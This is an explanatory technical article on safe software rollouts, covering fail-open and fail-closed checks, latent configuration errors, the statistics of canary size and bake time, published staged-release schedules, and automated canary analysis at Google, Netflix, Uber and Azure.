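Failing open suits checks that can be skipped for a while with little harm, such as Google's quota check. If it had failed open, some customers could have used more than their allowance for an hour or so. Instead it crashed, and requests from customers around the world failed. But the wider system that includes Service Control also confirms that each request is authorised, and if that check failed open, strangers could reach customers' data. Google's plan to separate the functions should allow the quota check to fail open without the authorisation check doing the same. Even a quota check shouldn't stay open indefinitely,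 since quotas can also protect shared equipment from overload.

Security checks should usually fail closed, meaning that the system refuses requests when the check itself fails. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that supports all its Gemini AI models. Customers received overload errors for almost two hours, until engineers had reversed the change and added capacity. The effect was similar to failing closed, though Google does not say that it designed the models to do this.

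The disruption was serious because customers' products depended on those models. Failing open could have been worse, because anyone who noticed the failure could have asked for material that the filter normally blocks, and Google could not have taken the answers back. Certain requests also triggered the disruption, so if the system had failed open, an attacker who discovered one of them might have been able to turn off the filter for everyone. Google's remedies were mandatory validation checkpoints in its rollouts and better alerts for the services that others depend on.

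### Settings that nobody reads until an emergency

A program may not read the settings for its backup systems until something else has failed. Xu and colleagues call a mistake in such a setting a latent configuration error. They examined 182 settings in six widely used programs, including the Apache web server, the MySQL database and HDFS, which stores files across many machines. The settings control functions such as backup, error handling and failover, the switch to a spare machine when the main one fails. For each setting, they compared the program's startup checks with how it later uses the value. They then entered a wrong value and caused the kind of failure in which the program would use it, for example by shutting down the main HDFS server, to confirm that the mistake did harm.

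Mistakes in 37 of the 182 settings, or 20%, could go unnoticed until an emergency. The share varied from 2 of 43 in MySQL to 17 of 44 in HDFS, which did not read most values until it needed them. A typo in one HDFS timeout stopped the spare machine from taking over, which made the whole service unavailable. The 20% does not apply to settings in general, because the study covered settings that are likely to have this problem.

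They also had records of customers' configuration problems from a large storage company that they could not name. Latent errors made up 48% of all cases but 75% of the most severe ones, so they were about 3.3 times as likely as other errors to be among the most severe. On average, engineers took about 30% longer to diagnose them.

The researchers then built PCheck, a tool that tests these settings at startup. It finds the code that will eventually use a setting and runs a harmless imitation of that code. For example, instead of opening a log file, PCheck only confirms that the file exists and that the program has permission to write to it. All the checks together took less than a second in each system.

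PCheck caught 44 of 58 latent errors. The 58 included the 37 that had inspired the tool, so the other 21, which had caused real failures, are a fairer test. It caught 15 of those, or 71%. Across all 58, it caught every type or format error, every undefined option, 14 of 19 wrong file paths, and 10 of 19 errors of other kinds.

The researchers also ran PCheck on 830 configuration files that people had posted in online forums and mailing lists. It reported 282 errors and only three false alarms. A blog commentary with the same title as the paper, *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage*, questions what counts as an error here, since a file can be correct on its owner's machine and fail on another. This is a fair doubt, because by the researchers' own count 188 of the 282 errors depended on the machine, for example because a path did not exist on the test computer.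 The other 94 did not, which is still many for a check that takes less than a second.

A startup check can also go out of date, because someone may later delete a file that existed when the program started. PCheck can repeat its checks while the program runs. For settings that no early check can reach, operators have to create the emergencies that would use them. Maurer describes drills at Facebook that ranged from causing a fault on one server to shutting down an entire data centre.

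### Faults that no one thought to check for

A validator catches only the kinds of errors its developers anticipated. CrowdStrike's validator checked rules against a definition because its developers expected mistakes in the rules but not in the definition. CrowdStrike later required a wildcard in field 21, which prevents a failure that is already known.

Some faults are hard to write rules for. Xu and colleagues point out that PCheck cannot find values that are valid but have the wrong effect, such as a timeout that is too short or a memory limit that is too low for a busy day. In the shop's file, a price of 15 where someone meant 12 would pass every layer of checks, because a difference check would show only one changed line and the checkout program would run without errors.

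Operators can also use fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see what breaks it. CrowdStrike completed such tests for the type of rule that caused its outage and began extending them to other types. Fuzz testing finds crashes that nobody predicted, but it cannot detect a wrong price. A test machine also never has exactly the same mix of software and traffic as the live system.

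A file that has passed every check therefore still needs a canary. Maurer reports that Facebook's system automatically tried each new configuration on a small set of servers and watched for crashes or other highly visible problems. This can catch faults that nobody predicted. But a short trial is unlikely to include a failover, so a canary would probably miss the HDFS timeout that an early check finds immediately.

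## Choosing who gets a change first, how many, and for how long

The faults a canary can reveal depend mainly on how many times people use the changed software before the rollout moves on. A brief trial with few users reveals only common faults. A longer or larger one reveals rarer faults, but it harms more people if the change is bad and delays every change waiting behind it. A rollout plan balances finding faults against harm and delay by setting who receives the change at each stage, what share of the system they make up, and how long the stage lasts.

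### The chance of seeing a fault

Take a fault that makes a fraction p of uses fail. Each use succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so n must be about 3/p. The table applies this rule to a canary that receives 1% of traffic at a busy service and at a small one.

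| Share of uses that fail | Uses needed for a 95% chance | Time needed at 1,000 requests a second | Time needed at 1 request a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |

A small service cannot find rare faults with a small canary, however long it runs, so the effort is better spent on tests or a larger canary.

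The rule also works in reverse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that if none of the n patients in a trial has a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Likewise, after 3,000 uses without a failure, a fault could still affect 1 use in 1,000. For very small samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 10 clean uses, the exact limit is 26%, compared with 30% from 3/n, and by 100 uses the two nearly agree.

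AWS (2021), a submission from Amazon's cloud division to a US standards agency, describes release pipelines that wait for a minimum amount of traffic at each stage, such as 100 requests of a particular type. A hundred requests have about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000. The minimum therefore mostly ensures that the new code has run at all, and catching faults this rare depends on the hours of bake time that go with it.

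The formula treats every use as an independent trial, which is often wrong. If a fault affects only people with a certain old phone, and it fails every time for them, the chance of catching it depends on how many customers are in the canary, not how many requests they send. If 1 in 1,000 customers has that phone, a canary of 50 customers has about a 5% chance of including one of them, even if the 50 send a million requests.

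The 3/p figure also assumes that someone recognises the failure. Most services always have some errors, so one more among 3,000 requests looks like noise, and operators usually need to see several failures beyond those in the control group. The figure is therefore a minimum. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* (2026) says that a canary of 10,000 users will reveal a tripled crash rate within hours, but that 1% of users is too small a sample to show meaningful differences in how much people use the product.

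### Trading size against time

The number of uses a canary gets is the traffic multiplied by its share and duration, so a 1% canary that runs for five hours gets as many as a 5% canary that runs for one. A fault with probability p per use causes three failures on average in 3/p uses, whatever the canary's size. A smaller canary therefore reduces only the failures that occur after the fault becomes apparent, while people or programs react.

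At 1,000 requests a second, a fault that affects 1 request in 10 causes one failure a second in a 1% canary and 25 a second in a 25% canary. If rollback takes five minutes, that is 300 failures against 7,500. A fault that affects 1 request in a million would cause, on average, fewer than one failure in those five minutes, even in the larger canary. Rollouts therefore start small and grow. The small stages catch common faults while few requests are exposed, and the large stages provide the many requests it takes to find rare faults, by which time any remaining fault is probably rare.

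The minimum size of the first stage depends on how the release system divides traffic. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen describe the system at CloudKitchens, a company that processes restaurant orders. The company originally made a canary by adding two servers, one with the new code and one with the old code for comparison. A service that already had 18 servers sent 5% of its traffic to the new code, but a service with only two sent 25%. CloudKitchens found even 5% too much, because at 1,000 orders a minute, a bad release reversed within three minutes could still affect 150 customers. It now sets the canary's share in the software that distributes traffic among servers, so a service with two servers can start with as small a share as one with 200.

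### Making the canary resemble everyone else

A canary can only reveal faults that its own machines and users would encounter, and a small canary chosen at random is likely to miss rare types of either. If 1% of a company's servers use an unusual processor, a canary of 20 random servers has an 82% chance of including none of them. The company would need about 300 random servers to be 95% sure of including one, but it could instead pick one server of each type.

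Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes a pilot phase in Azure, its cloud platform, that is still fairly small but exposes a change to a wider variety of hardware, such as servers with graphics processors or very large memory and several generations of ordinary processors. Before the pilot, changes go to canary regions, which are complete Azure regions with nearly all of the platform's services. Microsoft runs its own services there, along with those of some other companies and a few invited customers who make the patterns of use more realistic. Staff also deliberately cause faults in these regions and practise disaster recovery, which exposes changes to conditions that might not arise for months elsewhere.

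Time of day matters too. Microsoft sets bake times long enough to cover a full range of load, because office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour puts fewer people at risk but probably won't trigger those faults. A plan can limit early exposure and still test under heavy load by starting the first stage when traffic is low and making a later stage last a whole day.

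Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete piece of work takes, which may be hours for a job such as encoding a film. A payroll program that runs on the last day of the month would need a canary of up to a month, so its operators should run it on a past month's data instead.

Important customers with unusual settings are the hardest to cover. A bank may use a combination of settings that no other customer has, and a 1% random canary has a 1% chance of including it. Operators can ask such customers for a copy of their settings to test with, or give them a test system that receives changes early. Adding the bank's live system to every canary would also cover its settings, but it would expose the bank to every faulty change that reaches a canary.

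### Faults that need full load or a long run

Some faults don't appear in a small canary even when it perfectly resembles the whole system. For example, a new version might make two database queries per request where the old version made one. At 1% of the rollout the database does 1% more work, and at 25% it does 25% more. If the database can handle only 40% more than its normal load, it fails once the rollout passes 40%, for users of both versions. Operators could have predicted this at the first stage by comparing queries per request, but not by watching the error rate. Brooker (2022) argues that a new component can change the behaviour of the whole system around it, and that even the most ambitious testing will miss some faults because real use is stranger than the tests.

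Google's *Testing for Reliability* sorts faults by "order", which describes how failures grow with traffic. A fault of order 1 occurs when a request runs into broken code, so ten times the traffic brings ten times the failures. Most faults are of this kind. A fault of order 2 occurs when one request damages data that a later request reads. Both requests have to reach the new version, so failures grow roughly with the square of the traffic. A 1% canary therefore shows them at about one ten-thousandth of the rate of a full release, and the fault seems to appear suddenly in the last stages.

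Engineers can estimate the order, U, while a rollout is growing at a steady rate:

U = R × K / C

The order of a fault, U, can be estimated as R × K / C, where C is the number of failures reported so far, R is the current rate of reports, and K is the time in which traffic to the new version grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the rollout grows tenfold a day, K is about 10.4 hours. When 125 reports have come in and they now arrive at 12 an hour, U is 12 × 10.4 / 125, or about 1. If only 63 have come in and the rate is the same, U is about 2, because the failures are concentrated in the most recent hours. The estimate affects how engineers look for the cause. They can usually reproduce an order-1 fault by repeating the request that failed. With a higher-order fault, that request may succeed when repeated without the earlier requests that damaged the data.

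Detecting a slow fault depends more on time than on traffic. If a server has 4 gigabytes of spare memory and a new version leaks 10 megabytes an hour, the server runs out after about 17 days, and few operators would wait that long. But after 12 hours, memory use has risen by 120 megabytes and is still rising steadily, so a team that watches the trend can catch the leak before users notice. For a fault that depends on a date, such as an expiring certificate, no bake time is long enough, and it is better to set a test machine's clock forward.

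### A worked schedule

The plan below is for a service that receives 1,000 requests a second. The third column gives the rarest fault that has a 95% chance of appearing by the end of the stage, counting uses in earlier stages. The last two columns give the harm if every request in the exposed group fails, as the equivalent length of a complete outage. One assumes that the rollback finishes 10 minutes after the failures start, and the other that nobody notices until the stage ends.

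| Share | Bake time | Rarest fault likely to appear | Harm if reversed in 10 minutes | Harm if unnoticed to the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 1 in 12,000 | 6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 5% | 4 hours | 1 in 250,000 | 30 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 25% | 24 hours | 1 in 7.5 million | 2.5 minutes | 6 hours |
| 100% | None | | 10 minutes | No limit |

The change reaches everyone after 29 hours. If the rollout starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, the 5% stage starts at 10 a.m., the 25% stage at 2 p.m., and the full release at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, so every increase happens while engineers are at work.

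Even if nobody is watching, a total failure in the 1% and 5% stages would stay within the 43 minutes a month that a 99.9% commitment allows. The 25% stage depends entirely on monitoring, since an unnoticed total failure there would use up more than eight months of allowance. Total failures rarely go unnoticed for a day, but a fault that fails 1% of requests might, and if it lasted through all three stages it would use just under 4 minutes of the allowance.

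If the first 36,000 uses were typical, one clean hour at 1% means the failure rate is probably below 1 in 12,000, as the column of detectable faults shows. Many services would accept that rate for a release to everyone. The 5% and 25% stages exist to catch faults that the first uses could not show, such as those that depend on another kind of customer, the evening peak, or the load on a shared database. A stage that adds more of the same users at the same time of day adds little protection.

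The value of each stage depends on monitoring. Dauginis and Chen report that before CloudKitchens had a proper canary, it released to three regions with a 60-minute gap between them. This meant it could stop a bad release after it had reached a third of the traffic, but it did not detect many of them until they had reached the last region.

Some companies calculate the size of each stage during the rollout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes a method in which operators set the highest probability of harm they will accept. After each stage, a program uses the results so far to find the largest number of users that would keep the risk under that limit, then divides it by the predicted number of users to get the next share. The share never shrinks except to zero, and it stops growing at 50%, probably because equal halves give the most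 sensitive comparison. A stricter limit makes the rollout slower. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that one policy is unlikely to suit every organisation, since they differ in how much downtime they will tolerate.

### Published schedules

| Plan | Stages | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1%, 5%, 25%, 100% of users | 29 hours |
| Google's rule of thumb | 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 100% of traffic, in changing locations | One stage a day, so everyone has it on the fourth day |
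| Spotify | 1% or less, then 10%, 50%, 100% | A few hours to a day for the first stage |
| AWS | One server in one quiet region, then five waves of regions | Four or five business days |
| Microsoft Azure | Canary regions, pilot, then growing numbers of regions | Central policy sets the bake times |

Amazon's schedule is the most detailed. When the article in the AWS submission first appeared in 2020, the company had 24 regions, each with several separate groups of data centres called availability zones. Releasing to one zone at a time could have taken weeks, so teams group the regions into waves. In the article's example, the first wave is one region with few requests, the second is one busy region, the third is three regions, the fourth is up to 12, and the fifth is the rest.

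Each wave begins with one server, which handles at most 10% of requests in its region or zone. The pipeline waits at least an hour, then typically replaces no more than a third of the servers at a time, in one zone only. It waits at least 12 hours after the first wave and two to four hours after each later one. These minimum waits add up to little more than a day. Extra waits for individual zones, and a rule that releases start only during working hours, probably account for the rest of the four or five days. Many teams also avoid releasing on Fridays and in the late afternoon, since some faults take hours to appear.

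Amazon waits longest in the early stages because it learns most about a change there. The worked schedule does the reverse, with one hour at 1% and a day at 25%. Amazon's order is safer for a fault that appears after several hours, since only one region has the change by then. The worked schedule reaches a large group sooner, so it finds rare faults faster. A service with modest traffic has good reason to prefer it, because one quiet region might not get enough requests in 12 hours to reveal rarer faults.

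Amazon and Microsoft divide their rollouts by region, while Spotify rolls out to a share of users. Dividing by region contains faults better, because a canary that overloads a database usually affects only the databases in its own region. Customers can also keep a second copy of their system in another region, and Azure protects these copies by updating a region before its designated partner. But a single region is a poor sample of all customers, because customers in different regions are active at different hours and may use different products. A difference between two regions may therefore have nothing to do with the change.

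Teams also choose the order in which regions get a change. In a plan described in Microsoft (2017), a change goes from the canary and pilot regions to Asian regions with a light load, then to European regions with a medium load, and last to the busy American ones. This order delays the largest possible harm, but a fault that needs heavy load appears last, in four of the busiest regions at once. Amazon chooses one busy region for its second wave. If such a fault exists, this does more harm in that wave than choosing a quiet region would, but much less than finding the fault at the end.

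### When changes arrive faster than canaries finish

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. When two overlap, engineers may not be able to tell which change caused a problem, and tracking the system's state takes mental effort they need in an emergency. But if each canary takes 30 minutes, only 48 fit into a day. Beyond that, changes have to share a canary, and a single bad change makes the whole bundle faulty. If 2% of changes are bad, a bundle of k changes is faulty with probability 1 − 0.98^k. The table compares canaries that run around the clock with ones that run only during an eight-hour working day, when only 16 fit.

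| Changes a day | Changes per canary, 24 hours | Chance of a faulty bundle | Changes per canary, 8 hours | Chance of a faulty bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2% | 3 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4% | 6.3 | 12% |
| 200 | 4.2 | 8% | 12.5 | 22% |

As bundles grow, the disruption from faults increases faster than the chance of a fault, because operators who reverse a faulty bundle also reverse the good changes in it. With rollouts running around the clock, this affects about two good changes a day at 100 changes a day, and about 12 at 200. The good changes go back into the queue, and at the higher rate somebody has to find the bad change among four or five instead of two or three.

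AI coding tools are pushing many companies in this direction. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that AI agents wrote in full. (A pull request is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the main code.) That is 260 per working day, or more than five per canary if they all went through a single pipeline running around the clock. Companies of that size have many pipelines, so this comparison only illustrates the scale. The review also describes an internal Anthropic study that found engineers merging more pull requests per day. It cautions that such figures measure the volume of output and not productivity, but volume is what matters for release planning.

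Other numbers in the review are weaker evidence. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024, but that share could rise without any increase in the number of changes. Quality could also change, though Dauginis and Chen had seen no decline at CloudKitchens, which they credit to careful human review. If the share of bad changes rose by the factor of 1.7 that CodeRabbit found for problems in AI-written code, from 2% to 3.4%, a bundle at 200 changes a day would be faulty 13% of the time instead of 8%.

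A team with too many changes for its canary has several ways out.

The team can also shorten the canary. To give each of 200 changes its own, it would have to cut the time to about 7 minutes. With 1% of 1,000 requests a second, a 30-minute canary can find a fault that affects 1 request in 6,000, while a 7-minute canary can find only a fault that affects 1 in about 1,400. Raising the share to 5% more than restores the sensitivity, but it puts five times as many users at risk, and a 7-minute canary would still miss faults that take longer to develop.

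A service can start a new release before the previous one has finished every stage. At Amazon, the next set of changes enters the first step of wave 1 as soon as the previous set has moved on, which keeps bundles small. Cloudflare released new versions of one system more than 50 times in seven days in 2026, in waves that often overlapped. If each stage can hold only one release, the length of the longest stage, rather than of the whole schedule, limits how often the service can release. The worked schedule has a 24-hour stage, so the service would manage one release a day. At 100 changes a day, that single bundle would be faulty 87% of the time.

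In practice, newer versions have to replace older ones within the long stage. Each new version contains the earlier changes, so a change still runs for 24 hours with 25% of users, but in up to 48 successive versions. When a fault surfaces late, any of those versions could have introduced it. Frequent releases can also hide slow memory leaks, because each release restarts the program and clears its memory. The leak then causes trouble the first time releases stop for a long weekend.

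The most effective remedy is usually to divide the work among separate pipelines. AWS teams have separate ones for application code, configuration, operating system updates and so on, so that a blocked change in one does not hold up the rest. If 200 changes are split evenly among ten independent services, each service has 20, and every change can have its own canary with time to spare. Services are seldom fully independent, though. If two of them use the same database, their canaries can interfere, and the problem Google warns about returns.

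### Who goes first

The first group to get a change is exposed to its faults before anyone else. Operators choose that group mostly for technical reasons, but their choice also determines who bears the risk of changes that will benefit everyone.

Sometimes a new version can be tested on live traffic without any users getting it first. Google describes "teeing", in which a system copies live requests and sends them to both versions. Users see only the old version's answers, and the new version's are discarded or compared with them. This is fair to everyone and uses realistic traffic, but it is more complicated to set up than a canary, and it fails when requests have lasting effects, since a copied payment could charge the customer twice. The copies can also fill a cache that both versions use, which makes the new version look faster than it is.

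Employees are a natural next choice. They want the product to work, they know where to report a problem, and any fault harms the company's own business first. A firm with 2,000 staff who each use the product 20 times a day collects 40,000 uses a day, enough to find a fault that occurs in 1 use out of 13,000. But employees tend to have similar, recent equipment and fast connections, and they use the product differently from customers. They may also not feel free to refuse the change. If the change breaks the tools that engineers use for repairs, as happened at Cloudflare, the engineers will struggle to fix it, so it is safer to keep a few of them on the old version.

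Many companies release changes to free customers before paying ones. Cloudflare does this with the system just mentioned, and it updates the least critical groups quickly and often and the most critical ones slowly. Free users are numerous and varied, the company has promised them less, and an outage at a hobbyist's website usually does less harm than one at an airline. But free users also include charities and small newspapers, some of which depend on the service and cannot afford the paid version. Free users also can't test features that only paying customers have. The strongest objection is that the same customers take the risk every time. If a company made 50 releases a week and 2% were bad, free customers would meet a faulty release about once a week, and paying customers would rarely meet one.

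Volunteers have at least agreed to get changes early. CrowdStrike has early adopters, and Microsoft invites customers into its canary regions under the name "Early Updates Access Program". Volunteers may also benefit, since a customer that keeps a test copy of its system in a canary region can spot a problem before the change reaches its main system. However, volunteers are often enthusiasts who put up with faults and know how to work around them, so they report fewer problems and represent ordinary users less well than their numbers suggest. Some of the people affected may not have agreed either, since an administrator who signs up a hospital also signs up its nurses, who may never hear of it.

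A random share of all users is the most representative group and the fairest in one sense, because everyone runs the same risk. If a service has one faulty release a week and the same 1% of users always goes first, those users meet 52 a year. Choosing a new random 1% each time causes the same total harm, but each user meets a faulty release only about once every two years. Google advises changing the location of the servers at each stage to improve detection, and this spreads the risk in a similar way. The main objection to random selection is that it can expose the people a failure would hurt most.

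Operators also have to decide whether to select requests or users at random. If they send 1% of requests to the new version, most regular users will reach it, since someone who makes 100 requests a day has a 63% chance of doing so at least once that day. If they choose 1% of users and keep them on the new version, the other 99% never see it, but the chosen users may lose the service completely. Selecting requests is better when a failed request only means reloading a page, but selecting users is better when it means a lost order or damaged data, because the harm is confined to a small group that the company can identify and compensate.

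For most services, the best order is to try a change on copied traffic where that is safe, then on employees and volunteers, then on a random share of customers that changes with each release. Customers for whom a failure could be dangerous, such as emergency services, should come late, whether or not they pay. A fault that affects only these customers will still first appear in the final stage, so that stage should reach them a few at a time, and their own test systems should be updated well before.

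## Deciding whether to continue or stop

At the end of each stage, a person or a program decides whether to continue the rollout. A poor decision either lets a bad change through or stops a good one. Stopping good changes is also harmful, because engineers who see many false alarms start to dismiss the real ones.

### What to measure

A large service can report thousands of measurements, but each additional check makes the canary more likely to stop a good release by chance. Suppose that each check has a 5% chance of failing a good release, that the checks are independent, and that a release must pass them all. With 12 checks, the canary stops 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, of good releases, and with 100 checks it stops more than 99%. If each of the 12 checks is made strict enough to fail only 0.4% of good releases, the total falls to about 5%, but each check can then detect only larger differences.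 A dozen checks is therefore a sensible maximum.

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, report that Google teams got much better results from a few key measurements than from many, unless a detailed analysis justified more. A good measurement stays steady while the service is healthy and changes sharply when it is not, and they found such measurements surprisingly rare. *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends covering latency (how long requests take), errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full). Spinnaker scores measurements in groups, so good results for other measurements can hide a bad error rate. The guide advises marking vital measurements as critical, so that the canary fails if any one of them fails.

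Comparing only averages can miss harm to some users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the video starting. A new version could leave the average unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which would hurt viewers with slow connections, who are already the most likely to leave. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays. It also counts successful starts, because a video that never starts has no delay to record. This count can reveal faults that leave no error message.

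### Why the canary needs a fresh control group

The simplest way to judge a change is to compare measurements before and after it, but other things change in the meantime. On Azure, customers create more virtual machines on weekdays, so failed requests also rise on weekdays. A harmless release on Sunday night would look bad by Monday afternoon. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) also describes faults that appeared around the time of an operating system update on more than 200 groups of servers. Defective firmware had caused the faults, which began before the update.

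A control group removes this problem, but the servers already running are a poor choice for it. The canary's servers have just restarted, so their caches are empty and they may respond slowly for a while. A memory leak in the new version may also not have had time to show. Spinnaker's guide recommends starting new copies of the old version at the same time as the canary, in the same number and with the same amount and type of traffic, so that only the version differs.

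Making the control group as large as the new version's group matters most when a rollout adds up results across stages. Suppose a service has 100,000 users a day and, on either version, 1% of users have a failure on Monday and 3% on Tuesday. The new version goes to 1% of users on Monday and 50% on Tuesday. Over the two days, 2.96% of its users have a failure, compared with 1.67% of users on the old version, because most of the new version's users arrived on the worse day. The new version looks almost twice as bad, even though both versions had the same failure rate each day. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups creates or reverses a difference. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, from Uber, avoids it by giving the control group the same share of users as the new version at every stage and leaving everyone else out of the comparison.

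Unequal group sizes distort the comparison less within a single stage, when the group with the change and the control group cover the same hours. A larger control group also gives a steadier reference. Meta, for example, compares its one test region with the rest of its fleet. Once the rollout reaches everyone, there is no control group, so operators can only compare results from before and after the change.

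The two groups can also affect each other. Maurer warns in ACM Queue about trials that divide users but not servers. If the new version crashes a server, the control group's users on that server also lose service. The comparison may then show little difference because both groups got worse, so operators need to watch the servers as well.

Data from before the release is useful even when there is a control group, because a device that was slow last week will probably be slow this week, whichever version it runs. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) adjusts each device's result for its performance before the release. This removed enough noise to shorten a streaming service's canary test.

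### Google's Canary Analysis Service

Google's central Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It reads measurements but never alters the live system. A separate rollout tool makes each change and acts on the result of the evaluation.

1. The rollout tool installs the change on part of the service.
2. It sends the analysis service a list of the canary's machines or processes, a list of the control group's, and the period to compare. One request can contain several such pairs. If a new front end might send bad requests to the back end, one pair can compare front ends and another the back ends that serve them.
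3. The analysis service chooses the checks. A team can write its own, but if it doesn't, the service detects facts such as the program's language and its busiest types of request, and picks suitable checks.
4. For each check, it fetches the canary's and the control group's measurements over time, usually at least five minutes' worth. A statistical test turns them into a pass or a fail. One check might ask whether the canary's crash rate is significantly higher.
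5. It compares the results with those of similar past releases. If a check normally fails for this program, the service ignores the failure.
6. If any other check fails, the verdict is FAIL. Otherwise it is PASS, or NONE if the service could not reach a verdict because the systems it relies on were unavailable.

The verdict doesn't include a score or probability. Davidovič and Beyer reasoned that every rollout tool would need its own logic for acting on a score, and that a score based on rough rules would seem more precise than it was.

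The tests are simple. Some are textbook methods, such as Student's t-test, which compares two averages. Others imitate how a person would compare two graphs. The part that learns from past releases stores only how often each test passed or failed, not the underlying measurements. Davidovič and Beyer call this approach crude and inflexible, but they thought it would bring few unexpected risks. They also chose not to require engineers to know statistics. This made the service somewhat less accurate, but they credit it for the service's wide adoption. Teams that tried to build perfectly accurate canaries often ended up with rigid rules that blocked acceptable releases.

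The service's simple design has drawbacks. It looks for relative differences, so it handles measurements that are normally near zero poorly. A rise from one error to two, for example, is a doubling. It also fails a new version in each new location if that version takes twice as long per request, even when it does a much better job. And because the service learns from past behaviour, an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release will eventually cause it to treat the bad behaviour as normal and stop reporting it.

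Google had difficulty measuring how much the service helped. Its analysis suggests that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem. Groups that do not use the service have noticeably more postmortems, but they may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Checking more than once

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they check the results repeatedly. Most textbook tests are designed for a single check at a time chosen in advance. Used that way, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate fails 5% of good releases. Each further check is another chance for a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks, the test fails about 19% of good releases. The rate would be 40% if the checks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data, so their results are correlated.

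Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 releases are bad and that the canary catches all of them. If it checks the data once, it also stops 49 good releases, so 29% of its alarms are real. If it checks ten times, it stops 186 good releases, and about 10% of its alarms are real.

Lindon and colleagues found developers at Netflix repeatedly running tests meant to be used once. The researchers simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical, and ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the researchers' own sequential test raised none.

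A sequential test allows for all the looks in advance. One way to do this is to divide the 5% allowance among them. If the look after observation n gets an allowance of

0.05 × 6 / (π² × n²)

then the first look gets 3%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and so on. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the whole series comes to 5%, however long the test runs. Netflix uses a more efficient formula with the same guarantee.

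For each version, the test estimates the share of videos that start within any given delay, with a margin of error. It reports a difference as soon as the two versions' margins stop overlapping at any delay. With 1,000 observations, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points either way for a test that checks the data once and 8.7 for Netflix's sequential test, which needs about four times as many observations to reach 4.3. The sequential test detects small differences more slowly, but it can stop at any moment, which is a good trade-off when a fault is large.

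Netflix used the test on two real canaries, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. In one, the test took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in the delay before videos start. In the other, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing videos. Netflix's older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose to publish these two successes, and they don't show how often the test misses faults.

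A sequential test also needs a rule for approving a release, because a good release might never trigger the rule for stopping it. Developers choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and the release passes once the data show with enough confidence that any real difference is smaller.

Netflix's test for counted events, such as successful starts, assumes that they occur at a constant average rate. That is reasonable over a minute but not over a day, and a test on a rarely used device may take a day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a test that allows the rate to vary. If two equal groups run equally good versions, each new error is as likely to come from one group as from the other. An evening peak raises the number of errors but doesn't change the expected even split.

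Uber's framework runs a sequential test every hour and corrects for users who appear more than once. A hundred sessions from one person with a bad connection provide much less information than a hundred from different people, so a test that treats them as independent raises too many false alarms. To account for this, the framework divides users into ten groups and recalculates the result with each group left out in turn. If the result changes a lot, the test requires stronger evidence.

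In trials on a week of real data, the framework stopped at most 1.5% of releases that changed nothing. It caught 97% to 99% of releases in which the researchers had altered a key measurement by about 5%, but detection took 44 to 58 hours on average, depending on how quickly the rollout grew.

### Gandalf and overlapping releases

Azure could hardly follow Google's advice to run one canary at a time. Li and colleagues report that Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and that about 45% of its server clusters received several in a day. Microsoft built Gandalf to identify which rollout had caused a failure.

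Gandalf collects records of every deployment, performance data such as processor and memory use, and failures such as crashes, restarts and failed requests. It groups similar error messages into fault types and uses the past 30 days of data to predict how often each should occur. It investigates any count more than four standard deviations from the prediction.

Every fault then votes. On the server where it occurred, it casts a vote against each component that arrived before it, and a veto in favour of each component that arrived afterwards, which cannot have caused it. Gandalf adds these up across all servers. It counts the votes within 1 hour of the component's arrival, within 24 hours, within 72 hours, and over the whole period since, and gives these windows weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. With P votes in a window and B vetoes from the 72 hours before the component arrived, the window adds

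weight × log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

to the component's score, provided that P is greater than B.

Suppose that 50 servers receive a new disk driver, receive a new network program two days later, and crash half an hour after that. There are no vetoes, and all four windows count against the network program, so its score is 15 × log(51), or about 59. Only the two longest windows count against the driver, which scores about 12. Gandalf identifies the network program as the likely cause. Suppose instead that defective firmware had been crashing servers all along, with 30 crashes in the three days before the network program arrived and 35 in the three days after. The vetoes nearly cancel the votes, and the network program's score falls below zero.

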